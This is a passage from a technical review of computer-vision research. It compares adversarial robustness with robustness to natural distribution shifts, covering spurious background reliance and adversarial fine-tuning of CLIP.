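| ResNet-101 | Ordinary | 77.4 | 0.0 | 22 |
| ResNet-101 | 300 million Google images | 79.2 | −0.2 | 27 |
| ResNet-152 | Ordinary | 78.3 | 0.3 | 22 |
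| ResNet-152 | 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2 | 2.1 | 31 |
| ResNeXt-101 | Ordinary | 79.3 | −0.3 | 25 |
| ResNeXt-101 | A billion Instagram images | 82.7 | 1.6 | 30 |

In these pairs, networks trained on extra data scored 5 to 8 points higher under attack, while adversarially trained networks scored 36 points higher. Extra data did not always help. One version of ResNet-50 trained on about 14 million ImageNet pictures reached 80 per cent ordinary accuracy but 12.5 per cent under attack, well below the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy under attack. Different teams trained these networks with different settings, so the pairs are not controlled experiments, but they give little reason to expect much protection from natural data.

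The attacks were also mild. A budget of 0.5/255 is half of one brightness level in an ordinary image file. Taori and colleagues also warn that averaging over several attacks no longer gives a worst-case score. The small budgets may explain why Gaussian noise helped so much here, as it did against short attacks on the drawings of curved lines.

AdvProp, which trains on ordinary and adversarial images together, avoided the usual loss of accuracy. With AdvProp, the large network EfficientNet-B6 had an accuracy of 51 per cent under attack, compared with 34 per cent without it. Ordinary accuracy was 84.8 per cent rather than 84.1, and ρ was 0.8 points rather than 0.1. On some smaller versions of the network, ρ was slightly lower with AdvProp. Adversarial training therefore need not make a network worse on natural photographs, but the benefit on ImageNetV2 was much smaller than the benefit under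 attack.

### Photographs that one network got wrong

ImageNet-A is a set of photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues call natural adversarial examples. To make it, they downloaded photographs from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist and ran two ResNet-50 networks on them. They deleted every photograph that either network labelled correctly, or for which either gave the right label more than 15 per cent confidence. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 passed this filter. They then limited how often each kind of mistake could appear, which left 1,452, and chose 80 clear pictures by hand. The final set has 7,500 photographs in 200 classes, and they estimate that people label about 90 per cent of them correctly.

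Networks that played no part in selecting the photographs also misclassified most of them. A newly trained ResNet-50 got 2.2 per cent right and an adversarially trained one 1.7 per cent. Pre-training on about ten times as much labelled data raised accuracy to 11.4 per cent. The errors reflect weaknesses that many networks share, and making a network resistant to tiny pixel changes did not remove them.

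Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, but above that level each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. They attribute this sharp change in trend to the filter, which had removed the photographs that a ResNet-50 could recognise.

A high score on ImageNet-A therefore means that a network avoids certain mistakes that ResNet-50s made in 2019. A new search against that network could still find failures, perhaps among the photographs that the filter removed because the ResNet-50s classified them correctly.

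### Drawings, blur and French shopfronts

An early version of the study by Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness measures do not help with natural shifts. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues objected, and tested several kinds of data augmentation, which alters training pictures to give a network more variety. AugMix randomly combines simple alterations. DeepAugment randomly disturbs the internal workings of an image-processing network, then passes each picture through it, which produces odd textures and colours but leaves the object recognisable.

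The main test was ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects. An ordinary ResNet-50 mislabelled 63.9 per cent of them. The larger ResNet-152 mislabelled 58.7 per cent, and a ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix mislabelled 53.2 per cent. On 1,000 blurry photographs from Flickr, every method that helped with artificial corruptions also helped with the real blur.

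The methods helped much less on other shifts. Networks trained on North American shopfronts misclassified 27 per cent of new ones from the same region and 57 per cent of French ones. The best augmentation lowered the French error rate by only 1.3 percentage points. On photographs of clothing with changed size, viewpoint or zoom, no method helped much more than its gain in ordinary accuracy explained.

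Taori and colleagues then added ImageNet-R and the augmented networks to their own comparison. The ResNet-50 with both augmentations had a ρ of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, which confirms the benefit, but the augmented networks had no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. The two groups' measurements are reasonably consistent, because paintings and blur change texture and fine detail, much as augmentation does, while a French shopfront or a chair lying on its side changes what is in the picture. Many naturally rare inputs, such as an overturned lorry, also change what is in the picture, so augmentation probably helps less with them.

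Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues count a larger network's lower error as better robustness, while Taori and colleagues first subtract the improvement that its higher ordinary accuracy would predict. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger models tend to be more robust to shifts such as snow and cartoon style, partly because they are more accurate overall. A developer who only wants fewer errors can use the larger model whatever the reason for its lower error. The distinction matters more for transfer, because higher accuracy could improve robustness to both natural shifts and adversarial search.

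Adversarial training had mixed results on renditions. In the experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, it narrowed the gap between error rates on ordinary photographs and on renditions from 56 to 43.5 points, but only because errors on ordinary photographs rose more (from 7.9 to 25.1 per cent) than errors on renditions (from 63.9 to 68.6 per cent). But one adversarially trained network in the comparison by Taori and colleagues had a ρ of 22.7 and a τ of 5.7 on ImageNet-R, so it did better there than the network it started from. It also had extra layers for removing noise from its internal signals, which may explain some of the improvement.

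### Scores since 2020

Later models have surpassed the 2020 scores on ImageNet-A. DeiT-base, which uses the newer Transformer design, got 28.2 per cent in an early test. According to *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024), a large version of DINOv2, which learned from 142 million unlabelled images, got 71.4 per cent, while the smallest version in the same comparison got 34.1 per cent. These two versions differ by only 5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, so ImageNet-A still exaggerates differences in ordinary accuracy.

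Scores on ImageNet-R have risen less. A network trained on Instagram images labelled 75.8 per cent of it correctly in 2020, but Instagram contains many drawings, so the test may not have been much of a shift for that network. *DINOv2* (2023) reported 87.8 per cent for a large model trained on pictures with captions.

Better scores on natural shifts have not brought matching resistance to attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 models and found no statistically significant correlation between scores on shifted pictures and scores under attack, each divided by the model's ordinary accuracy. For Transformers, training on the larger version of ImageNet raised the score on shifted pictures from 0.61 to 0.69 and lowered the score under attack from 0.21 to 0.17. Adversarial training raised the score under attack from 0.12 to 0.52, but the score on shifted pictures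 only from 0.60 to 0.63, a difference that could be chance. Since ordinary accuracy fell from 82 to 74 per cent, undivided accuracy on the shifted pictures probably fell slightly, from about 49 to 47 per cent. The shifted pictures were renditions, sketches, silhouettes and other changes of style, so the results may not apply to re-collected photographs.

One kind of training improved both scores. Models that first learned from unlabelled images and then trained fully on ImageNet scored 0.24 under attack and 0.73 on shifted pictures, while ordinary models of the same designs scored 0.16 and 0.58. Hesse and colleagues think larger pre-training datasets are probably part of the reason. Since the training targeted neither kind of robustness, it looks more like a common cause of both gains than a sign that one kind carried over to the other. A score of 0.24 also means the attacks still succeeded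 on about three-quarters of the pictures these models would otherwise have labelled correctly.

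## Adversarial training and reliance on image backgrounds

Most photographs of ducks have water in them, so a network trained on them may come to rely on the water as well as the duck, and then mislabel a duck on a lawn, which is a naturally rare input. The water is a spurious feature, since it goes with the right answer in the training data without determining it, unlike core features such as the bill and feet. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found that most of their adversarially trained networks relied more on backgrounds than ordinary networks did, and lost more accuracy when the backgrounds changed. Several researchers had blamed adversarial examples on networks' use of spurious features, which might have suggested that adversarial training would help with inputs like the duck on a lawn.

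### What an attack adds to the error

Their explanation starts with a linear model that predicts a number y as a weighted sum of the features. The true y depends only on the core features, plus a little noise. Let s² be the model's mean squared error without an attack. If an attacker can change the features by up to ε in the ℓp norm, they can move the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖_q, where θ is the vector of weights and 1/p + 1/q = 1. The norm ‖θ‖_q is the Euclidean length of θ for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of the weights' absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack.

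The attacker always pushes the prediction away from the truth, so an error of size e grows to e + ε‖θ‖_q. Squaring this and averaging over bell-curve errors, whose average size is c₁s, gives the adversarial loss:

$$L = c_2 s^2 + (c_1 s + \epsilon\|\theta\|_q)^2, \qquad c_1 = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80, \quad c_2 = 1 - c_1^2 \approx 0.36$$

Ordinary training only has to make s small. Adversarial training also has to keep the weights small, which can justify a larger s.

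The example in the table has one core feature and one spurious feature, each with variance 1, and a correlation of 0.9 between them. The target y equals the core feature plus noise of variance 0.01, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 1. The last column shows the ordinary error if the correlation later disappears.

| Weights (core, spurious) | Length of weights | Ordinary error | Adversarial loss | Ordinary error without the correlation |
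|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.17 | 0.01 |
| (0.707, 0) | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.71 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| (0.47, 0) | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| (0.44, 0.31) | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.42 |

With unlimited data, ordinary training would find the weights (1, 0), which ignore the spurious feature. Shrinking the core weight to 0.707 makes the model less accurate but lowers the adversarial loss, because the attacker can't move the prediction as far. The weights (0.5, 0.5) have the same length as (0.707, 0), so the attacker can move the prediction just as far, but the ordinary error is lower because the spurious feature makes up for most of the missing core weight. Moving weight from the core feature onto the spurious one therefore lowers the adversarial loss further.

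When the correlation breaks, the ordinary error of (0.5, 0.5) rises from 0.06 to 0.51, while that of (1, 0) stays at 0.01. The spurious feature accounts for only half of that 0.51. Nearly all of the rest comes from the core weight being too small, which would also happen in an adversarially trained model with no spurious feature available. The last two rows, which give the lowest adversarial loss without and with the spurious feature, are a fairer comparison. The model that uses both features has an error of 0.11 while the correlation holds and 0.42 once it breaks, compared with 0.29 in both cases for the model without the spurious feature.

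Moayeri and colleagues made the same kind of comparison in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the share of weight on the spurious features grew with the attacker's budget. Models that used all five features were consistently more sensitive to a broken spurious correlation than models restricted to the core features.

### Why ℓ∞ attacks differ

An attacker with an ℓ2 budget has to divide it among the features they change. An ℓ∞ budget limits only the largest change, so the attacker can alter every feature by the full ε, and spreading the weights no longer protects the model. In the example, the absolute weights of (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) both add up to 1, but (0.5, 0.5) has a higher ordinary error. Its adversarial loss under an ℓ∞ attack is therefore 1.45, compared with 1.17 for (1, 0).

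This fits *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023), which shows that ℓ∞ adversarial training of a linear model closely resembles the lasso, a method that sets many weights to exactly zero. The ℓ2 version resembles ridge regression, which tends to share weight among correlated features.

Spurious features become useful under an ℓ∞ attack if they have a larger scale than the core features. Suppose the spurious feature in the example varies three times as much. A weight of 0.167 then has the same effect as 0.5 did before, and the same ε is a smaller change relative to the feature's normal variation. The weights (0.5, 0.167) have an adversarial loss of 0.77, lower than any model could reach with the core feature alone. Similarly, in a photograph, a budget large enough to disguise the markings on a wing may be far too small to make a lake look like a field.

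Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is limited by its assumptions of unlimited data and of core and spurious features in separate parts of the input. Backgrounds roughly fit the second assumption, but an object's colour may not.

### Twenty networks on five benchmarks

To see whether real networks behave this way, Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 publicly available networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet. These were ResNet-18s and ResNet-50s, each trained at five ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. Adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy. ResNet-50's fell from 75.8 per cent to 56.1 per cent at the largest ℓ2 budget and 54.5 per cent at the largest ℓ∞ budget. The researchers therefore looked mainly at how much accuracy changed when the background changed.

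ImageNet-9 sorts ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes. In two of its versions, the objects are pasted onto new backgrounds, taken from another picture of the same class in one version and from a random class in the other. The background gap is the difference in accuracy between the two. Nine of the ten ℓ2 networks and five of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger gap than the ordinary networks. With random backgrounds, the ordinary ResNet-50 lost 9.7 per cent of its accuracy and the ResNet-50 with the largest ℓ2 budget lost 18.9 per cent.

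The Waterbirds dataset consists of photographs of birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports that the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network, trained a new final layer on these pictures, and compared accuracy on birds in their usual surroundings with accuracy on birds in the wrong ones. All ten ℓ2 networks and six of the ten ℓ∞ networks had a larger difference in accuracy than the ordinary network of the same design. On both datasets, the difference grew almost steadily with the perturbation budget used in training.

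Two further benchmarks, RIVAL10 and Salient ImageNet-1M, mark which parts of a picture belong to the object. The researchers added noise either to those parts or to the rest and compared how much accuracy fell. On RIVAL10, which has ten classes, adversarial training under either norm made networks less sensitive to the object relative to the background. On Salient ImageNet-1M, which has a thousand classes, only ℓ2 training had this effect. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that with so many classes, a small change can make a background match the wrong class, so backgrounds have a smaller scale in the theory's sense.

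The fifth benchmark, ObjectNet, provides weaker evidence. The ratio of ObjectNet accuracy to ImageNet accuracy was lower for the adversarially trained networks. The equivalent ratio for ImageNet-C, whose corruptions affect both object and background, stayed roughly constant. But ObjectNet changes more than backgrounds, and a ratio may not fully correct for the adversarially trained networks' lower ordinary accuracy. In the comparison of 204 classifiers, ordinary accuracy was enough to explain most ObjectNet scores.

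Lower accuracy might also explain some of the reliance on backgrounds. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites an earlier study that found more accurate networks rely on backgrounds less. But accuracy is unlikely to explain all of the reliance. Each ℓ2 network in the test has an ℓ∞ counterpart of similar accuracy, and the ℓ∞ network is less accurate in nine of the ten pairs. If accuracy were the only cause, the ℓ∞ networks should have shown the larger gaps.

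Moayeri and colleagues repeated the tests on six other network designs and got broadly the same results. In a wider version of ResNet-50, the background gap at the largest ℓ2 budget was 50 per cent larger than without adversarial training. However, some of the wider networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks seemed to rely on backgrounds less than the ordinary one did. The linear theory can't explain this, because its ordinary model already puts no weight on the spurious feature.

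### Spurious features that help under attack

If adversarial training favours spurious features because they are hard to attack, then adding such a feature to the data should make even a network trained without it more robust. Moayeri and colleagues tested this by tinting CIFAR-10 pictures. They usually made the first five classes redder and the other five greener, by raising one colour channel by 0.25, and they varied how often the tints were swapped. They trained ResNet-18 networks without adversarial training and attacked them on test pictures with the same mix of tints. As the tint became more reliable, accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as accuracy without an attack.

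The tint is probably so useful because it is large. A shift of 0.25 is about eight times the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so an attacker with that budget can't undo it. The experiment is contrived, but changing the lighting instead of the colour gave a similar result, and so did using real backgrounds. The researchers fine-tuned their adversarially trained networks on ImageNet-9, once with backgrounds from the right class and once with random ones, and tested each network on the kind of picture it had been tuned on. Matching backgrounds raised accuracy both with and without an attack, and in nearly all cases the gain was larger under attack.

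These results are compatible with the older view that spurious features make networks vulnerable. That view mostly concerns faint patterns that a small perturbation can create or erase, whereas a lake or a strong tint is hard to create within the attack's perturbation budget. A feature is more useful against an attack when changing it takes more of that budget, but it helps on a naturally rare input only if it still predicts the correct label there.

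Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, found a similar pattern with textures. They filtered ImageNet pictures to keep only about 5 per cent of the spatial frequencies, searching for those most useful for each class. For some classes, these frequencies were enough for recognition. A ResNet-18 recognised 66 per cent of the complete pictures of window screens and 94 per cent of the filtered ones. Across four networks, classes with such shortcuts held up better than other classes under an attack of 4/255 but did worse on the renditions in ImageNet-R. The attack took only a single step, and the shortcut classes were also easier to recognise in ordinary pictures. This greater ease may explain some of their advantage under attack, but not their worse results on renditions, where the usual texture is often missing.

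### When adversarial perturbations reduce the reliance

In January 2026, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, identified conditions under which perturbations make a classifier rely less on a spurious feature. In their model, even the core feature leaves some doubt about the label, so an ordinary classifier already uses the spurious feature and there is something to reduce. Each feature forms two overlapping bell curves, centred at μ and −μ. Its separability is

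$$m = \mu^2/\sigma^2$$

where σ² is the variance of each curve. A larger m means less overlap and an easier feature to classify by. The core feature has separability m₁ and the spurious one m₂. A third quantity, ζ, is the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The test data are balanced, so there the spurious feature is right only half the time.

Adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the classifier does. Wang, Pan and Wang replace it with two steps. They fit a classifier to unaltered data, use it to perturb every training example, and then fit a second classifier to the perturbed examples. With one number per feature and variances of 1, their formula for the second classifier's weights under an ℓ∞ attack simplifies to

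$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{c\mu_2 - \epsilon}{\mu_1 - \epsilon}$$

Here c is a discount for the spurious feature's exceptions. It is close to 0 when the feature agrees with the label half the time and approaches 1 as the exceptions disappear. The attack subtracts ε from both features, which takes proportionally more from the weaker one. If μ₁ is 2 and cμ₂ is 1, an attack of 0.5 lowers the spurious feature's relative weight from 0.5 to 0.33. If the values are the other way round, it raises the relative weight from 2 to 3. (The discount also shifts slightly with ε, which this arithmetic ignores.)

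With a moderate correlation, c is small, so the core feature is usually stronger and ℓ∞ perturbations improve accuracy on the balanced test. With a nearly perfect correlation, they help only if the core feature is more separable. If the spurious feature is more separable and the correlation is severe, either kind of perturbation, ℓ∞ or ℓ2, can make the classifier worse. An ℓ2 attack takes more from whichever feature has more weight, so it does not penalise the weaker feature as an ℓ∞ attack does. It brought no consistent improvement.

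Experiments on two-dimensional synthetic data matched these calculations, both with the two-step method and with standard adversarial training. The main calculations used a budget of only 0.01, and Wang, Pan and Wang did not test photographs, where separability is hard to measure. Their result might explain why the wider ResNets seemed to rely less on backgrounds after ℓ∞ training, but it has not been tested on those networks.

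The two theories are more similar than their terms suggest. Multiplying a feature by three triples its scale but leaves its separability unchanged, because μ and σ grow together. But the 2026 calculations fix every variance at 1, so a more separable feature also has centres that are further apart relative to ε. The calculations therefore can't show whether separability matters independently of scale, which Moayeri and colleagues had already identified as a factor.

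For photographs, a more direct remedy is to change the background during training. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* does this with a detector trained on 287 roughly annotated examples to distinguish object from background. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) changes the perturbation instead. Networks trained on ordinary adversarial perturbations of Waterbirds pictures relied heavily on the background. Networks trained on plausible alterations, which turn a picture into a believable example of the other class, relied more on the bird. Their accuracy on the worst-performing group was 12 per cent higher than with standard training.

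### Resistance to attacks in unseen domains

Resistance to attacks can carry over to kinds of pictures absent from training. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and tested them on a domain left out of training, such as sketches. Half of the training loss came from ordinary pictures and half from attacked pictures, with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255. The table gives accuracy in per cent. PACS contains the four styles just mentioned, OfficeHome and VLCS contain everyday objects from different sources, and TerraIncognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations. CAMELYON17 contains tissue images for tumour detection, with four hospitals used for training and a fifth for testing.

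| Dataset | Ordinary training: unseen domain, no attack | Adversarial training: unseen domain, no attack | Adversarial training: familiar domains, under attack | Adversarial training: unseen domain, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.2 | 75.3 | 76.0 | 56.7 |
| OfficeHome | 58.9 | 52.2 | 52.3 | 34.0 |
| VLCS | 74.6 | 69.2 | 58.8 | 47.1 |
| TerraIncognita | 44.1 | 27.5 | 52.9 | 4.0 |
| CAMELYON17 | 93.6 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 61.0 |

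Ordinary networks scored below 2 per cent under attack in every case, even in familiar domains. The adversarially trained networks kept much of their resistance in four of the five unseen domains. In the unseen hospital, for example, about two-thirds of their correct answers survived the attack. A stronger form of adversarial training raised accuracy under attack in both familiar and unseen domains. Similarly, *RobustBench* (2020) had found that CIFAR-10 networks with higher accuracy under attack on the original pictures also tended to have higher accuracy under attack on shifted versions.

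This is compatible with the results on backgrounds, because Alhamoud and colleagues' main result concerns attacked pictures from a new domain, while Moayeri and colleagues tested mostly unattacked pictures with unfamiliar backgrounds. A network can resist small perturbations to a picture of a waterbird on land and still call the bird a landbird. The two studies agree on unattacked pictures, since adversarial training lowered accuracy in all five unseen domains. But most of that loss also appeared in the familiar domains, so it is only weak evidence that the shift caused extra harm.

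TerraIncognita is an important exception. Accuracy under attack fell from 52.9 per cent at familiar camera locations to 4.0 per cent at unseen ones. Only about one in seven correct answers at unseen locations stayed correct under attack, compared with nearly three in four at familiar locations. A new camera location brings a new background, so reliance on the old backgrounds may be part of the reason, though Alhamoud and colleagues did not test this. They also found that a standard measure of visual similarity between domains did not predict how much certified robustness would carry over. With randomized smoothing, the average certified radius on PACS fell by only about 6 per cent in the unseen domain, while the loss of certified accuracy was about four times as large in the unseen hospital as on PACS.

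None of these networks were trained on the new domain. Earlier researchers had found that adversarially trained networks often do better than ordinary ones on a new task if developers can fine-tune them on examples from it. Alhamoud and colleagues attribute the difference in results to access to those examples. A developer who can collect pictures from the new hospital may therefore get a benefit from adversarial training that a developer who must release the system without them would not.

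## Image-text models trained on web-scale data

The networks that relied more on backgrounds after adversarial training were trained only on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs. In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, an image-text model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP classifies unusual photographs far more accurately than ordinary ImageNet networks, but small optimized changes to the pictures can reduce its accuracy to zero.

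### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP consists of an image encoder f and a text encoder g. Each is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image and text embeddings have the same length, so a picture can be compared directly with a text. For each batch of captioned pictures, training adjusts CLIP's parameters to move each picture's embedding closer to that of its own caption and further from those of the other captions in the batch.

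After this, CLIP can sort pictures into classes without any training for that task, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text t_k for each class, such as "a photo of a duck". For a picture x, CLIP calculates

$$s_k = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(t_k)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(t_k)\|}$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, and picks the class with the highest s_k. An attacker with a copy of the model can follow the gradients of the same formula, changing the pixels so that the picture becomes less similar to the right text and more similar to a wrong one.

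### Unusual photographs and optimized changes

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP L/14-336, a version that takes 336-by-336-pixel images. It correctly labelled 76.6 per cent of ImageNet's test photographs, 77.5 per cent of ImageNet-A and 89.1 per cent of ImageNet-R. When they attacked 1,000 images from each set, using 100-step searches and an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0 per cent on all three.

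An ordinary ResNet-50 is about as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet but got only 2.2 per cent of ImageNet-A right, partly because that set contains only photographs that other ResNet-50s had misclassified. CLIP showed no measurable resistance to adversarial search, despite its 75-point lead on these naturally rare inputs.

CLIP also fails under changes much smaller than 4/255, a budget that might be too large to reveal any resistance. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* tested a smaller version of CLIP with a budget of 1/255. The model's accuracy averaged 62 per cent over 14 datasets without an attack and 0.05 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks.

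CLIP's tolerance of natural changes also has limits. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much ordinary edits such as JPEG compression, brightness changes and blur altered the image embeddings of six CLIP and DINOv2 models. The embeddings often changed substantially. Glass blur lowered the accuracy of a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by 9.4 per cent, which is a real loss but far smaller than the loss under adversarial attack.

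### More data and larger models

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models, with training sets of 1.2 million to 22 billion images, on pictures altered in six ways: random shifts in colour and brightness, two families of overlaid geometric patterns, changes involving added objects, the corruptions of ImageNet-C and the renditions of ImageNet-R. The attack success rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the alteration, fell by 3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training data and by 13.4 points for each tenfold increase in model size.

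These figures overlap, because larger models usually get more data. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, they obtained

$$A = 137.67 - 0.46\,\log_{10} N_{\text{data}} - 12.53\,\log_{10} N_{\text{model}}$$

where A is the attack success rate in per cent, N_data the number of training images and N_model the number of parameters. Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images lowers A by about 13 points according to the separate estimate for data, but by only 2 points according to the joint one. With 36 models that also differ in design and in the quality of their data, the joint estimate is rough. The best model, the largest DINOv2, had an attack success rate of 10.3 per cent after training on 142 million carefully selected images. Two models trained on about 155 times as many images did almost as well.

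Zimmerli and colleagues call all these alterations attacks, but none came from a search against the model under test, so the trend concerns unusual inputs more than adversarial search. They leave gradient-based attacks to future work. One of the 36 models, OpenAI's CLIP L/14, is a lower-resolution version of the model that scored zero in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

Even among fixed alterations, learning to handle one kind did not always help a network with another. The same researchers fine-tuned three ResNet-50s, continuing to train the finished networks on new pictures, half of which had geometric patterns over them. The networks learned to cope with patterns of new shapes, sizes and angles, but not new colours.

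Scale seems to help against adversarial search when developers combine it with adversarial training. Zimmerli and colleagues cite earlier research on CIFAR-10 in which larger networks and more synthetic training images raised accuracy under strong attacks. Accuracy levelled off near 90 per cent, partly because some of the altered images fooled people too.

### Brief adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial training typically takes five to ten times as much compute as standard training, and CLIP already takes a lot of compute to train. Most researchers have therefore briefly fine-tuned the trained model's image encoder on adversarially altered ImageNet pictures. Two widely used methods are TeCoA and FARE. TeCoA searches for changes that make the picture less similar to the text for its correct class, then adjusts the encoder to restore the right answer. FARE, which needs no labels, searches for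 changes that move the picture's embedding as far as possible from the original one, then trains the encoder to keep the two close.

The table gives results from Wang and colleagues. The number before each slash is the percentage accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the number after it is the accuracy under an attack of 4/255. A dash means they reported no result. TeCoA and FARE both start from OpenAI's L/14 and use a training budget of 4/255. OpenCLIP is an openly available counterpart of CLIP, and ΔCLIP is the researchers' own model, trained adversarially from the start.

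| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP L/14 | 75.5 / – | 70.8 / – | 87.8 / – | 68.9 / – |
| OpenAI CLIP L/14-336 | 76.6 / 0 | 77.5 / 0 | 89.1 / 0 | 71.7 / 0 |
| OpenCLIP L/14 | 72.8 / – | 46.5 / – | 84.9 / – | 59.9 / – |
| TeCoA L/14 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 19.8 / 3.0 | 74.4 / 41.9 | 39.6 / 13.1 |
| FARE L/14 | 70.8 / 35.4 | 23.7 / 2.6 | 80.2 / 40.7 | 43.9 / 9.7 |
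| ΔCLIP H/14-336 | 74.8 / 60.0 | 46.1 / 21.6 | 91.3 / 81.5 | 63.3 / 42.9 |

Fine-tuning gave CLIP considerable resistance to attacks on ImageNet, but its accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 70.8 per cent to 19.8 with TeCoA and 23.7 with FARE. Ordinary accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed with TeCoA and fell by less than five points with FARE, so a developer who tested only on ImageNet could easily miss the loss on ImageNet-A. With a smaller training budget of 2/255, TeCoA raised ImageNet accuracy to 80.1 per cent, but accuracy on ImageNet-A fell to 32.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the encoder overfits to ImageNet, whose pictures are much less varied than those CLIP was first trained on.

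Fine-tuning on ImageNet does some of this harm even without attacks. *The Geometry of Robustness* (Chopra, Halbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that a smaller version of CLIP started with 32.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-A. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this to 22.5 per cent, a loss of about 10 points. The adversarial methods TeCoA and FARE lowered it to 5.1 and 6.0 per cent, losses of about 28 and 27 points.

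Chopra and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy with a method called GRACE, which freezes CLIP's original parameters and trains a small correction to them. It also trains the model to tolerate disturbances to that correction and keeps the embeddings of ordinary and attacked pictures similar. GRACE reached 20.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-A, close to ordinary fine-tuning. Under an attack of 4/255, its accuracy on ImageNet was 25.4 per cent, slightly higher than TeCoA's 24.4.

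Whether GRACE's loss is small depends on the comparison. WiSE-FT, a non-adversarial method that also keeps the parameters close to their original values, retained 32.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-A, which is nearly all of CLIP's original accuracy and 12.6 points more than GRACE. Both methods moved the parameters by less than a tenth of their original overall size, so distance from the original model cannot explain the gap. Adversarial training may account for much of it, though the methods also differ in other ways.

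Another approach changes the texts used in the attack. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to lower CLIP's score for how well each matched a single phrase, such as "a photo of a dog". Every attack lowered that score. When they compared the altered pictures with richer descriptions of each class, the score fell for only 64.8 per cent of them, and for 28.6 per cent when they also compared separate parts of each picture. This suggests that training against one phrase produces too narrow a defence, though it doesn't show that the richer scores are secure, since the attacks had not targeted them. Fine-tuning with attacks against many descriptions at once raised accuracy under attack by at least 3.85 per cent on average over 15 datasets not used in the fine-tuning.

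### Adversarial training from the start

Wang and colleagues trained ΔCLIP on DataComp-1B, a collection of more than a billion captioned web images. At each training step, a search altered the images so that they matched the wrong captions, and training then adjusted the image encoder to restore the right matches. To save computation, they began with small images and two-step searches, then moved to larger images and searches of up to four steps. Training covered about 5.8 billion examples, including many repeats, and took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

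The resulting model does well on many natural shifts and also resists attacks. On ImageNet-R it scored 91.3 per cent, slightly higher than the 89.1 per cent for OpenAI's model, and its accuracy under attack was 81.5 per cent. On Stanford Cars, a test of telling car models apart, it scored 91.7 per cent without an attack and 88.0 per cent with one. FARE's accuracy under the same attack was only 12.7 per cent.

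ΔCLIP still did poorly on ImageNet-A, scoring 46.1 per cent, about 31 points below OpenAI's model at the same resolution. Under attack, its score fell to 21.6 per cent. Attacks removed about half of its correct answers on ImageNet-A, but only a fifth on ImageNet and a tenth on ImageNet-R. Images with unusual content seem easier to attack, perhaps because the model classifies them with less confidence even before the attack.

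Part of the 31-point gap probably comes from the training data. Models trained on OpenAI's private dataset tend to score high on ImageNet-A, and OpenCLIP, which had no adversarial training, got only 46.5 per cent. But OpenCLIP is a weak comparison because it is smaller, with about 430 million parameters compared with nearly a billion for models of ΔCLIP's type, and it learned from fewer images. It also takes images at a lower resolution, and OpenAI's model scored nearly 7 points higher when only the resolution was increased. A copy of ΔCLIP without adversarial training might therefore score well above 46 per cent.

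Wang and colleagues did not report results for such a copy, so we cannot tell how much accuracy was lost to adversarial training. They also gave ΔCLIP richer, computer-written captions and trained it to write captions itself, so its higher score on ImageNet-R cannot be credited to adversarial training. The results do show that one model can combine high accuracy on drawings, sketches and ObjectNet's odd viewpoints with substantial resistance to adversarial search. Such resistance therefore does not require the severe losses seen after brief fine-tuning.

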